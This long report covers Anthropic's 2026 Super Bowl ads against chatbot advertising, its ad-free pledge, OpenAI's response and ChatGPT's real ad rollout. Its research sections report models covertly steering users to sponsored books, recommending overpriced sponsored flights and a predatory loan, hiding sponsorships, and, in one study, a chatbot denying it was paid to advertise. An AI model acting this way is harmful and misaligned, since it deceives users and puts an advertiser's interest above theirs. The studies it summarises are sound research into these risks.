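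The best evidence is the launch announcement in Creative Salon, which quotes the second tagline as the punchline of the in-game spot. The announcement is undated, but it describes the broadcast as still to come and predicts the audience. It also gives the line as "a time and a place", while the aired version was "a time and place", which suggests that the wording wasn't copied from the broadcast. Famous Campaigns' *Claude campaign imagines a dystopian ad-filled future* (2026) described the films in very similar language on February 5, so some version of the announcement was probably circulating by then.

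Anthropic therefore probably planned a separate line for television before Altman objected. Anthropic or Mother could instead have revised the announcement between Wednesday and Sunday, since a few words at the end of a commercial can be replaced quickly if the network will accept a new version. But a hurried concession fits the evidence less well. Biscuit Filmworks still quoted the original tagline in its Creative Circle entry after the game, which would be odd if the makers had come to regard it as a mistake.

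A review by lawyers or by NBC may also have prompted the change. American networks check commercials before airing them and can ask an advertiser to support a factual claim. "Ads are coming to AI" is a factual claim, and an opinion would have passed such a check more easily. This is a guess, because neither the coverage of the change nor the makers' award entries mention a review.

It is also unclear whether the pregame spot ended with the new line or the original. The launch announcement and Briefly's *Anthropic's ad skewering OpenAI was the big winner*, a summary of a Business Insider article, attribute the new line to the 30-second in-game spot. Fortune reported the day after the game that all the films carried the original tagline, which was true of the online versions.

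## Anthropic's case against ads in chatbots and the experiments that test it

The films don't explain why a company would build a chatbot that turns advice into a sales pitch. Anthropic gave its reasons in the pledge, where it promised that users would not see sponsored links next to their conversations, that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers, and that Claude would not promote other companies' products unless users asked. The promise covers ads shown separately from Claude's answers as well as ads blended into them, like those in the films.

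Anthropic argued that a conversation with an AI assistant is an unusually bad place for ads, though it did not object to advertising in general. In the pledge, it acknowledged that ads help people discover new products and keep services such as email free. It also said that it runs ads itself and has customers in the advertising industry.

### The argument

Anthropic argues that people reveal much more to a chatbot than to a search engine, a point Ben Thompson had made to Altman as a reason to sell ads. Anthropic added that people expect sponsored results from a search engine, and it cited its own analysis of Claude conversations, which found that an "appreciable portion" dealt with sensitive or deeply personal subjects. The analysis is evidence for the argument, but Anthropic gave no percentage and did not compare the conversations with searches.

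Anthropic then argued that advertising gives an assistant a second aim besides helping the user. Its example is a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would go through possible causes, such as stress, surroundings and habits, and focus on whatever seemed most useful to the user. An ad-funded assistant would also have a reason to consider whether the conversation was a chance to make a sale. Anthropic conceded that the two aims often coincide. They can differ when, for example, the best advice is to go to bed at the same time every night, which earns an advertiser nothing. Anthropic is reasoning from incentives here, and it assumes that a company lets its advertising business affect the answers, which OpenAI had promised not to do.

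If ads affect the answers, users may be unable to tell which aim produced a given recommendation. Anthropic cited no research for this claim, but it is the easiest part of the argument to test, and several researchers have tested it.

Anthropic made a different case against ads that are kept separate from a chatbot's answers. A company that sells them earns more when people spend longer with the chatbot and come back more often, but the most useful conversation might be a short one. This is a prediction about how a company would behave, and Anthropic offered no data for it. Anthropic has a similar incentive, because many of its customers pay by usage and a longer conversation can earn it more, although those customers can see what they are charged.

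The last step in Anthropic's argument is that advertising tends to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on it, blurring boundaries that were clear at the start. Anthropic appealed to the history of ad-supported products without naming any. The short history of ads in AI products is mixed. Forrester reported in February that Perplexity's advertising business appeared to be "on ice" after little more than a year. Google's ads, by contrast, can appear above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, according to a survey of current products in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). This would support Anthropic's prediction only if Google had begun with stricter limits.

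Anthropic also argued that adding a commercial goal to a model could have unpredictable results, because developers do not fully understand how the goals they set turn into specific behavior. This more technical argument received less attention than the rest of the pledge, but experiments have since given it some of the best support.

### What Anthropic conceded

The pledge is much milder than the films. Anthropic wrote that more transparent ads, or ads that users choose to see, might avoid some of the problems it described. It declined to use them because it expected advertising to expand, so its case against carefully labelled, optional ads depends largely on that prediction. One film opens on the word "Treachery", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that other AI companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions".

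The pledge allows Claude to help with shopping, but only when the user, not an advertiser, starts the process. Anthropic said it wanted Claude to help people find, compare and buy products, and eventually to handle a purchase or booking from start to finish.

That rule covers who begins a transaction, but Anthropic did not pledge to refuse a commission from the seller. If it took one, a user could ask for running shoes, see no advertising, and still be talking to an assistant whose maker earned more from some shoes than from others. A flat fee on every sale, like the 2% that Altman once suggested, would reduce the problem, although Anthropic would still earn more when people bought something.

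### Whether the promise can be withdrawn

Some commentators described the pledge as permanent. SQ Magazine headlined its article *Anthropic To Not Include Ads In Claude Chatbot Ever*, and EgoistAI's *Claude Goes Ad-Free* called the promise a structural commitment rather than "ad-free for now".

Anthropic pledged that Claude "will remain ad-free", with no end date but also without "ever" or "permanently". Later in the pledge, it said it would be open about its reasons "should we need to revisit this approach". MacRumors' *Anthropic Promises Claude Will Remain Ad-Free* (2026) called that sentence an out, and eMarketer's *Anthropic bets on trust over ads in AI chat* also read it as leaving open the possibility of ads.

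MacRumors and eMarketer probably read the sentence correctly, though it is slightly ambiguous. "This approach" could mean only the free and cheaper versions of Claude, since the sentence ends a paragraph about using them to give more people access. But the same paragraph says that Anthropic wants to expand access without selling users' attention or data to advertisers, and the whole section is about how the company makes money. On the outlets' reading, Anthropic has promised users only an explanation if it changes its mind.

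Anthropic's legal structure does not make the promise permanent either, though it affects who could end it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose: developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose does not mention advertising. After the sale, a company belonging to the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the board. Outside shareholders would therefore struggle to force ads on Claude against the founders' wishes, but the people running Anthropic could still decide to introduce them.

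### Claude's record up to December 2026

Claude appears to have stayed ad-free for the ten months after the pledge. Rijo examined the prospectus in late October and found no ad tier, no sponsored answers and no sign that Anthropic intended to sell ads. In late November, Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reported that the company still ruled out ads in Claude, while advertisers were growing more interested in reaching its users.

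Anthropic has not yet had to sacrifice much to keep its promise. Its revenue rose from $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. Rijo reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, the only profitable quarter among those Anthropic disclosed, and about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. Programmatic Spain suggested that these commitments and the share sale could test the policy. A company growing this fast has little need of advertising, though the promise would be harder to keep if growth slowed while the computing bills continued.

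Rijo attributes the revenue to metered usage and subscriptions, and mentions no commissions from sellers. Anthropic's rule about shopping may be harder to apply to its newer products. MacRumors described Claude Duet, which Anthropic introduced on October 21, as a "proactive" agent, meaning it can act without waiting for a request. If such an agent suggested a purchase, it would be unclear whether the user had started the process. This gap in the rule isn't evidence that Anthropic has broken it.

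### Whether people notice a blended ad

In an early experiment, reported in *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and asked 179 people to use it for about half an hour. Participants planned meals, wrote stories and drafted cover letters, believing the study was about the chatbot's personality. One group saw no ads, another saw unlabeled ads blended into the answers, and a third saw the same kind of ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer that contained one. Within each group, some people used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and others used the stronger GPT-4o.

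Most people who received ads noticed the products but not that they were ads. Depending on the group, between 67% and 88% noticed products or brands, and fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. The label helped less than one might expect. About 49% of the people who had it in front of them did not notice it, and only three or four clicked on it. (The paper's introduction gives 49% as the share who did not notice any ads, but the detailed results show that it refers to the label.)

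The experiment is also relevant to how much people disclose. Tang and colleagues' system built a profile of each user from no more than 30 minutes of conversation to help it choose products. In one case it worked out the person's age range, gender and occupation, and eventually their interests and personality traits. A participant who opened the label and saw such a profile called it "creepy".

Some of the ads were as intrusive as those in Anthropic's commercials. One participant, apparently a teacher, asked for help with a cover letter, and the chatbot wrote a sentence praising the design tool Canva into the letter. Another asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise. It said no, and the participant later complained that it had lied.

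Tang and colleagues made their ads unusually frequent, putting one in every answer to which a product was even remotely relevant, or nearly eight per conversation. Fewer ads would annoy people less but might be harder to notice. The researchers did not measure purchases, and each combination of model and advertising had only about 30 people, so small differences between groups mean little.

### Whether blended ads change what people choose

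*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a much larger study, measured which books people chose. The researchers asked 2,012 American eBook readers to each pick a book to receive from a catalog of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

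Afterward the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The accuracy score in the table is the share of those guesses that were right, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Participants could also swap their book for $1, and could reconsider after learning which books were sponsored.

| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books | Change in share keeping their book after the reveal |
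|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, at the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, first in the row, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot told to promote them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

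The large jump came when the model started to promote the books. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference as long as the chatbot described every book neutrally. This supports Anthropic's concern about ads that influence answers but weakens the broader idea that any commercial message in a chatbot is dangerous.

The users in the films notice the pitch, but in the experiment only 22.3% of the people whose chatbot openly promoted books reported any bias, and only 14.6% did when the model concealed the promotion. The model was less persuasive when it concealed the promotion, but it still led about twice as many people to sponsored books as would be expected by chance.

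The models promoted sponsored books partly by neglecting the alternatives. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and added caveats to the unsponsored ones. Salvi and colleagues found that conversations in which the models did more to play down the unsponsored books were more likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored one. They did not vary these tactics experimentally, so they could not prove that the tactics caused the choices. Ads blended into a conversation this way would be hard to police, because every sentence about the sponsored book could be true.

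The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not statistically significant, but the margins of error leave room for a real reduction of up to about 12 percentage points. The two groups also took part about two weeks apart, the labelled one between February 9 and 11, just after the Super Bowl. If news about chatbot ads had made people warier by then, the labels would look more effective than they were. It seems safe to conclude that labels don't neutralize a persuasive chatbot, though they may still have some effect.

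How much harm the chatbot did is less clear. Between 30% and 39% of people kept their book instead of taking the dollar, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had genuinely convinced people. It could also mean that little was at stake. The system had already matched the books to what people asked for, so a sponsored book may have suited them almost as well as another, and they were not spending their own money. The stakes would be higher with a payday loan, and the researchers said they could not tell whether their results would apply to financial products.

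The five models showed no significant differences, so Claude could apparently sell books about as well as its competitors. Anthropic keeps Claude free of ads as a business decision, not because Claude is unable to advertise.

### How models behave when a company has a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models without human participants. They had each model act as a booking assistant and recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other. The standing instructions asked the model to prioritize sponsoring airlines but did not require it, so the model could put the customer first without disobeying.

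Most did not; 18 of the 23 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among the best-known models, the rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. These results directly support the second step of Anthropic's argument, at least for a company that passes its commercial aim on to the model. The sleep example seems realistic in that case.

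Claude did worse at disclosing sponsorships, which users would need to know about to judge its advice. In another test, the customer asked to book a flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative. When Claude Opus 4.5 did, it left out the sponsorship about 98% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5.1. Claude almost never described the sponsored flight more favorably than the one the customer wanted, though.

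The results also support Anthropic's warning about unpredictable behavior. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often in almost every case, with rates that often exceeded 90%. Models also treated customers differently according to their apparent wealth, though nobody had asked them to. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

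One test closely resembles the film *Deception*, in which a friend recommends a payday loan. When the sponsor was a predatory lender and the user's question made a loan relevant, GPT-5.1 recommended the loan 71% of the time. This makes the scene more plausible than it looks, although the researchers, not OpenAI, had supplied the sponsor and encouraged the model to promote it.

Users may have a simple defense. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the work on twelve models and found that a request for a comparison table, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. The request gave no such protection when the sponsored product was itself harmful. The finding weakens the claim that users are helpless against a blended ad, but only for users who know to ask. Most people in the other experiments did not realize that anything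 was wrong.

These tests also relied on a few lines of instruction. A company selling blended ads would presumably train its model to do so and check the results. That training could make the model better behaved or just better at selling. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

### What happens to trust when people find out

Blended ads did not reduce trust when people failed to recognize them. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, people who used GPT-4o rated the version with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the version without ads, partly because some mistook the advertising links for references. The labelled version scored lower than the unlabelled one on every measure. Opinions became much harsher once the survey began asking about advertising, and 26 people called it manipulative. The questions may have caused some of this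 change, because people who had seen no ads also disliked the idea.

A disclosure can reduce trust even when the ad is relevant. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which users explicitly asked for a product, an ordinary shopping request of the kind the films leave out. When the researchers added an advertising disclosure, users trusted the AI less because they considered it less neutral. This makes transparent ads a less attractive compromise for the company selling them, since it loses trust only if users notice the label.

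*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studied a chatbot with a hidden incentive to manipulate its users, which is a broader problem than advertising. Participants whose interface exposed the chatbot's tactics rated its good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 for those without the interface. After the researchers explained the deception to everyone, both groups trusted AI in general less than they had at the start. If blended ads had the same effect, people who felt cheated by one company's chatbot might also trust Claude less, which would give Anthropic a commercial reason to care how its competitors advertise.

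People's behavior changed less than their opinions did. In the book experiment, learning about the sponsorship reduced the share who kept their choice by only about five percentage points, so the survey answers alone probably overstate how many people would act on their anger.

### How far the experiments apply to separate ads

None of these experiments reproduced the ads in ChatGPT, which OpenAI keeps separate from the answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* lists Microsoft's Copilot ads as separate too. The nearest equivalent was the chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and it had only a small effect on people's choices. It was still less transparent than a separate ad, because the sponsored books sat unlabelled in the same row as the rest.

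The strongest evidence for Anthropic's argument therefore concerns blended ads, the kind its films show and OpenAI had ruled out. Its argument against separate ads relies on predictions that they will reward time spent over usefulness and gradually expand. The book experiment can't test either prediction, because its sessions typically lasted only 11 minutes. Researchers would need to follow similar users with and without ads for months and check whether the ad-supported chatbot began to prolong conversations without becoming more useful.

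Economic theory doesn't settle the question. According to *Monetizing Intelligence*, better answers can make advertising more valuable, which would give an ad-funded company a reason to improve its chatbot. But improving the ad-supported tier also makes people less willing to pay for a version without ads, which gives the company a reason not to improve it. In the paper's model, some users who see the most ads are better off than they would be if the company sold only subscriptions, while users on plans with fewer or no ads are worse off.

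## OpenAI's objection and the ads ChatGPT has carried since

ChatGPT had no ads when Sam Altman attacked Anthropic's films on February 4, so the dispute was about planned ads. OpenAI started testing them on February 9, the day after the Super Bowl, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Reporters who described the test as weeks old before the game were presumably counting from the January announcement. ChatGPT has now carried ads for ten months, so they can be compared with both the films and OpenAI's promises.

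### The charge of dishonesty

Altman began his post on X by saying that the commercials were funny and that he had laughed, as quoted in *Sam Altman responds to Anthropic’s ‘funny’ Super Bowl ads*. By PC Gamer's count, he then wrote another 400 words, most of them hostile.

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest," saying that OpenAI's most important principle for ads forbade exactly what they showed. "We are not stupid and we know our users would reject that," he added. He accused Anthropic of "doublespeak" for using a deceptive ad to criticize deceptive ads that were only theoretical.

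Altman was right that OpenAI had ruled out ads blended into ChatGPT's answers. His word "dishonest" is harder to justify, since satire exaggerates and, as Bort noted, OpenAI did intend to match ads to conversations. TechRadar's *‘I wonder why Anthropic would go for something so clearly dishonest’* observed that the difference between ads below answers and ads inside them is crucial to Altman but not central to a 30-second commercial.

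Altman's remark about users is weaker than his appeal to the principle. Users can't reject ads they don't notice, and in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, fewer than a quarter of those whose chatbot openly promoted sponsored books reported any bias. If OpenAI blended ads into its answers, it would face less resistance from users than Altman suggested.

### Who pays for free access

Altman said access to AI mattered more. He wrote that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than people in the United States used Claude, so OpenAI had a "differently-shaped problem". He said Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI also wanted to reach billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had made the same case in Davos two weeks earlier. She said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026)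 that OpenAI's mission was not "for the benefit of humanity who can pay".

Altman gave no figures for the Texas comparison, and it is doubtful. Texas has about 9% of the country's population. If Texans use ChatGPT as much as other Americans do, EMARKETER's forecast for 2026 implies that ChatGPT's weekly users in Texas make up a little under 3% of the country's internet users, compared with 5.4% for Claude nationwide. On those numbers Altman was wrong by a factor of about two, even counting Texans who pay. But the forecast covers all of 2026, and Claude may have had far fewer users in early February, so the comparison could have been true when he made it.

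The line about rich people is misleading. Claude also has a free version, and its standard subscription costs about as much as ChatGPT Plus, around $20 a month. On February 11, a week after the post, Anthropic gave free users several features it had kept for subscribers, including creating files and connecting Claude to other services. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from companies. OpenAI does have the cheaper entry-level subscription, its $8 Go plan, which had reached 171 countries by January.

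Altman's underlying argument is better than his comparisons. OpenAI has far more free users to pay for, so Anthropic's ability to run a free chatbot without ads doesn't prove that OpenAI could. In February, OpenAI also announced that people on the free tier could turn ads off in return for fewer free messages a day, so those who accept ads get more use of the chatbot.

However, ads earned little per user at first. At the end of August, ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year and ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is at most a dollar per user a year, compared with $96 from a Go subscriber. Ads probably covered only a small part of the cost of free access in 2026, although OpenAI could reasonably expect them to cover more later.

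### The charge of control

Altman also accused Anthropic of wanting to control what other people do with AI. He said it blocked companies it disliked, including OpenAI, from using its coding product and now wanted to dictate other companies' business models. Ars Technica reported that he called the company "authoritarian". Kate Rouch, OpenAI's chief marketing officer, made the same accusation. "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control," she said, playing on the opening word of the pregame film.

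Anthropic does limit who may use Claude and for what, but OpenAI has rules of its own. Making fun of a business model doesn't stop anyone from adopting it, and Anthropic had accepted in its pledge that other companies might reasonably decide differently about ads. Even if the charge is true, it doesn't make ads in a chatbot any better or worse.

Anthropic relied largely on its marketing and published statements, Goldman (2026) wrote in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, and did not answer Altman point by point. The different tagline on television was probably not a concession to him. OpenAI's staff continued to criticize Anthropic during the game. Daniel Steigman, who worked on Codex, posted that he preferred OpenAI's positive outlook on AI to Anthropic's negative one, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reposted it.

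### Parodies and hoaxes

The quarrel prompted a hoax before the game. Somebody built a fake website for a story, attributed to the trade publication Ad Age, claiming that OpenAI had changed its own Super Bowl commercial at the last minute. Rouch called it a "fake headline and entire fake website", and the reporter named as the story's author said she hadn't written it. Brockman dismissed a related Reddit post as "fake news". Goldman found no truth in the story.

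TBPN, the talk show whose hosts had criticized the commercials, made a parody website called Claude With Ads that mocked Anthropic's promise. Unlike the fake Ad Age page, it was recognizably a joke. None of this is evidence about advertising in either chatbot, but it is a reason to be cautious with screenshots and headlines from that week.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI set out five principles for advertising on January 16. The first was that ads must support its mission of making AI widely available. Another, "answer independence", was presumably the one Altman had in mind. It said that ads would not influence answers and would always be separate and labelled. OpenAI also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell them users' data. Users could turn off personalization, clear the data used for ads, or pay for an ad-free version. Finally, OpenAI said it put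 trust ahead of revenue and did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

It added some rules for the test, which appear below beside what the films show.

| | In the films | In OpenAI's January text |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the ad | Inside the advice | At the bottom of the answer, separate from it |
| Label | None | Always |
| Who delivers it | The adviser, in the same voice | A sponsor, in its own box |
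| Relation to the conversation | Usually close | Relevant to the current conversation |
| Subjects | A mother, a body, a business, an essay | No ads near topics such as health, mental health or politics |
| Age | One user is a student | No ads for people who say they are under 18, or whom OpenAI predicts to be |
| User's options | None shown | Dismiss the ad, ask why it appeared, turn off personalization or pay |

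OpenAI's rules would probably have kept ads out of some of the films' conversations. The talk with a therapist could count as mental health and the workout plan as health, though neither is certain. The therapy conversation, for example, is about trouble with one's mother, which is not an illness. The student might be under 18 and therefore not be shown ads. The rules would not exclude ads from the conversation about a business idea, in which the woman is offered a payday loan.

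By the time the test began, OpenAI was choosing ads based on the user's past chats and past responses to ads as well as the topic of the current conversation. Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026) noted that personalization was on by default and that turning it off left the ads matched to the current conversation, though doing so did stop OpenAI from drawing on old chats.

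### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

In October, OpenAI explained its system for ads in ChatGPT, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarized the explanation.

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. It searches an index for ads whose numbers lie close to those of the conversation. A meal kit might turn up here.
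3. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and nominates candidates. It considers what the user wants over several turns of the conversation, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.
4. Separate checks deal with eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, while filters apply the advertiser's targeting and budget, enforce OpenAI's policies and remove duplicates.
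5. An auction, not the language model, settles the placement and the price.
6. A last check can block an ad that looks inappropriate or arrives too late. ChatGPT shows the ad below its reply, and another model writes a neutral introduction to it.

Advertisers have less control on ChatGPT than on a search engine. They write "context hints", which describe the conversations they want to appear in, instead of buying keywords, and they never see the conversations. In an interview, *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, Asad Awan of OpenAI said this privacy was one reason for the company to match ads to conversations itself.

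The models, services and code that handle ads are separate from those that write answers, so a failure in the ad system doesn't hold up a reply. The separation also makes it unlikely that ads directly influence an answer. They could still influence answers more slowly, for instance if OpenAI came to prefer versions of ChatGPT that attract more clicks.

Outsiders have checked part of the account. In April, AI Beat (2026) reported on an analysis of ChatGPT's web traffic, which found that the ads arrive in the same stream of data as the answer, in between its words. The ads and the answer could still come from separate systems, because the order in which data reach a browser does not show which model wrote them.

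The same analyst, Buchodi, also found tracking code on merchants' websites that reports to OpenAI which products people view (*Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system*). Each ad carries encrypted tokens that let OpenAI connect the visit to the ad. The tracking doesn't break OpenAI's January promise to keep conversations from advertisers, because the data go from merchants to OpenAI. But the January text didn't mention that OpenAI would learn what people did after leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly described the tracking tools in May, in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026).

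### Whether the ads stayed out of the answers

The largest outside sample comes from SE Ranking, a company that sells search marketing software, including a tool for tracking ChatGPT ads. The company put 50,006 commercial questions to ChatGPT in the United States on July 23, and about 26% of the answers came with an ad (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). Every ad appeared alone, below the answer.

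SE Ranking also checked whether the advertiser appeared in the answer above its ad. ChatGPT mentioned the advertiser's brand in 4.44% of these answers and cited its website in 3.63%. If OpenAI were selling these advertisers places in its answers, the figures should be much higher. They can't rule out a subtler bias, such as a slightly less favorable description of an advertiser's competitor. To detect that, someone would have to ask the same questions many times from accounts with and without ads and compare the answers. In January, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights had warned that ordinary users have no way to audit such influence.

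In an academic audit, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa reached the same conclusion about placement. They set up 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations. They wrote that the ads were "clearly separated" from ChatGPT's text and generally promoted a company rather than a particular product, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. In November, *Ads for Agents* (2026) still described ChatGPT's ads as appearing below the response, apart from the generated text.

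A hurried reader may not notice the separation. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* called the ads "barely-distinguished" from the answer, since OpenAI marked them only with a grey background and the word "Sponsored". It compared them with Google's search ads, which lost their colored background over the years. The worry is fair, since many people in Tang and colleagues' experiment overlooked a "Sponsored" link. But that link sat beside text that was itself an ad, while ChatGPT's ads appear in a separate box, which still sets them apart for a reader who misses the label.

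### Ads near sensitive conversations

In SE Ranking's sample, ChatGPT showed ads with 28.69% of the healthcare questions, or roughly 700 of them. The rate was 2.64% in Google's AI Mode, which SE Ranking had tested with the same questions. For news and politics, the rates were 28.76% in ChatGPT and 6.8% in AI Mode.

OpenAI had said that ads were "not eligible to appear near" such topics, so the healthcare figure looks like a breach, though it may not be one in every case. SE Ranking used commercial questions and sorted them into subjects itself, and comparing electric toothbrushes, for example, doesn't involve disclosing a diagnosis. The politics figure is even weaker evidence of a breach because many of the questions were about newspaper subscriptions. Deda also noted that the sample couldn't show which ads OpenAI had blocked.

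Still, several hundred healthcare ads are hard to explain by saying the system failed to detect the subject. Only 5% of the ads in that category were as unrelated to the question as an ad picked at random, one of the lowest rates in the study, so the system evidently matched most of these questions to a related product. Either OpenAI defined "health" much more narrowly than most readers would, or it did not enforce the rule well.

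Ads appeared with about 13% of the questions on relationships, one of the categories closest to the films, and half of those ads had no real connection to the question. Somebody asking about dating apps for a serious relationship saw an ad for Quince, which sells clothes and jewelry. The most frequent advertiser in the category was QuickBooks, an accounting program, rather than a dating site like the one advertised in *Betrayal*.

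Ads appeared far more often with business questions, about 38% of the time, and the leading advertiser was BestMoney, a site that compares financial products. A woman who asked the free version of ChatGPT about her business idea could well have seen an ad like this below the answer. This is the closest ChatGPT's actual ads came to *Deception*, though a comparison site is very different from a loan at 400% a year.

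### Who sees the ads

The academic audit also bears on Altman's argument about access. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers, using accounts designed to resemble people from neighborhoods with different incomes. The odds of receiving an ad fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 in median household income. Compounded over a $50,000 difference, that leaves the richer account with a little over a third of the poorer one's odds.

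This result compares simulated accounts with one another. It doesn't measure whether poorer people see more ads overall, as one would expect given that people who pay for Plus see none. The researchers could not tell whether the result came from advertisers' targeting, OpenAI's system or the conversations they had simulated, and they did not treat it as evidence of deliberate discrimination. They found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

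Go has carried ads from the start, but Plus and the more expensive plans seem to have stayed free of them, as OpenAI promised. When users started posting screenshots of ads in late March, the marketer Glenn Gabe confirmed that he saw none on a Plus account, Search Engine Land reported. However, OpenAI promised always to offer "a paid tier that's ad-free", and *ChatGPT Shows Ads* pointed out that this wording would allow ads in other paid tiers.

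### How the business grew

OpenAI's ad business had an annualized run rate of $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. It reached $1 billion by August 31, less than 200 days after the launch. By October, OpenAI counted more than 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries, although The Information counted 83 countries. In early December, Friar said the rate had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) warned that the $3 billion figure might reflect a seasonal peak. A full year at that rate would be less than a tenth of the $35 billion in revenue OpenAI projected for 2026.

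Advertisers' results were uneven. SE Ranking bought ads and got 1,263 clicks but very few sign-ups, perhaps because the professionals it wanted to reach tend to pay for the plans without ads. Agencies were complaining on LinkedIn of poor performance several days before the $1 billion announcement, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI countered with a single hand-picked example, an online retailer that had earned three times what it spent.

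The ads changed along with the scale.

| | At launch in February | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go users | Logged-in adults in the United States | Users in 89 countries, and people who aren't logged in |
| Image generation | No ads | Visual ads while ChatGPT makes the image |
| Format | One card with a headline, text, picture and link | Also product carousels and visual ads |
| Buying | A small group of advertisers, paying per view | Self-service, with payment per click and bidding for outcomes such as sales |
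| Targeting | Conversation, past chats, responses to ads | Also location, device platform and custom audiences |
| Position | Below the answer, with a label | Below the answer, with a label |

Several of these changes removed limits that OpenAI had set at the start. Intelligibberish had listed logged-out sessions and image generation among the places without ads. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* explained that OpenAI then extended ads to logged-out users because advertisers couldn't find enough ad space to spend their budgets. This makes the promise about minors harder to keep, since a logged-out visitor has no account that could record an age. Ads during image generation came on October 5, with OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

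Modern Retail (2026) reports that OpenAI relied largely on a single ad format for about five months before product carousels, which show several items side by side, arrived in August. Custom audiences let an advertiser target a group it has defined, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's February statement that it would build guardrails against narrow targeting, though the two could be compatible if the groups have to be large.

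OpenAI also opened ChatGPT's ad space to Amazon's advertisers in September, according to Hale's *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (2026). To fill unused space, it then signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software places ads across many websites, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. So OpenAI, which had earlier lacked enough space for its advertisers, now had unsold space in at least some markets.

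### How the satire and the prediction held up

The films were right that a chatbot would choose ads based on what people tell it. By default, ChatGPT chooses ads using past conversations as well as the current one. The films were also right that ads would appear near personal subjects, though ChatGPT's ads were often much clumsier than the films' ad for height-boosting insoles.

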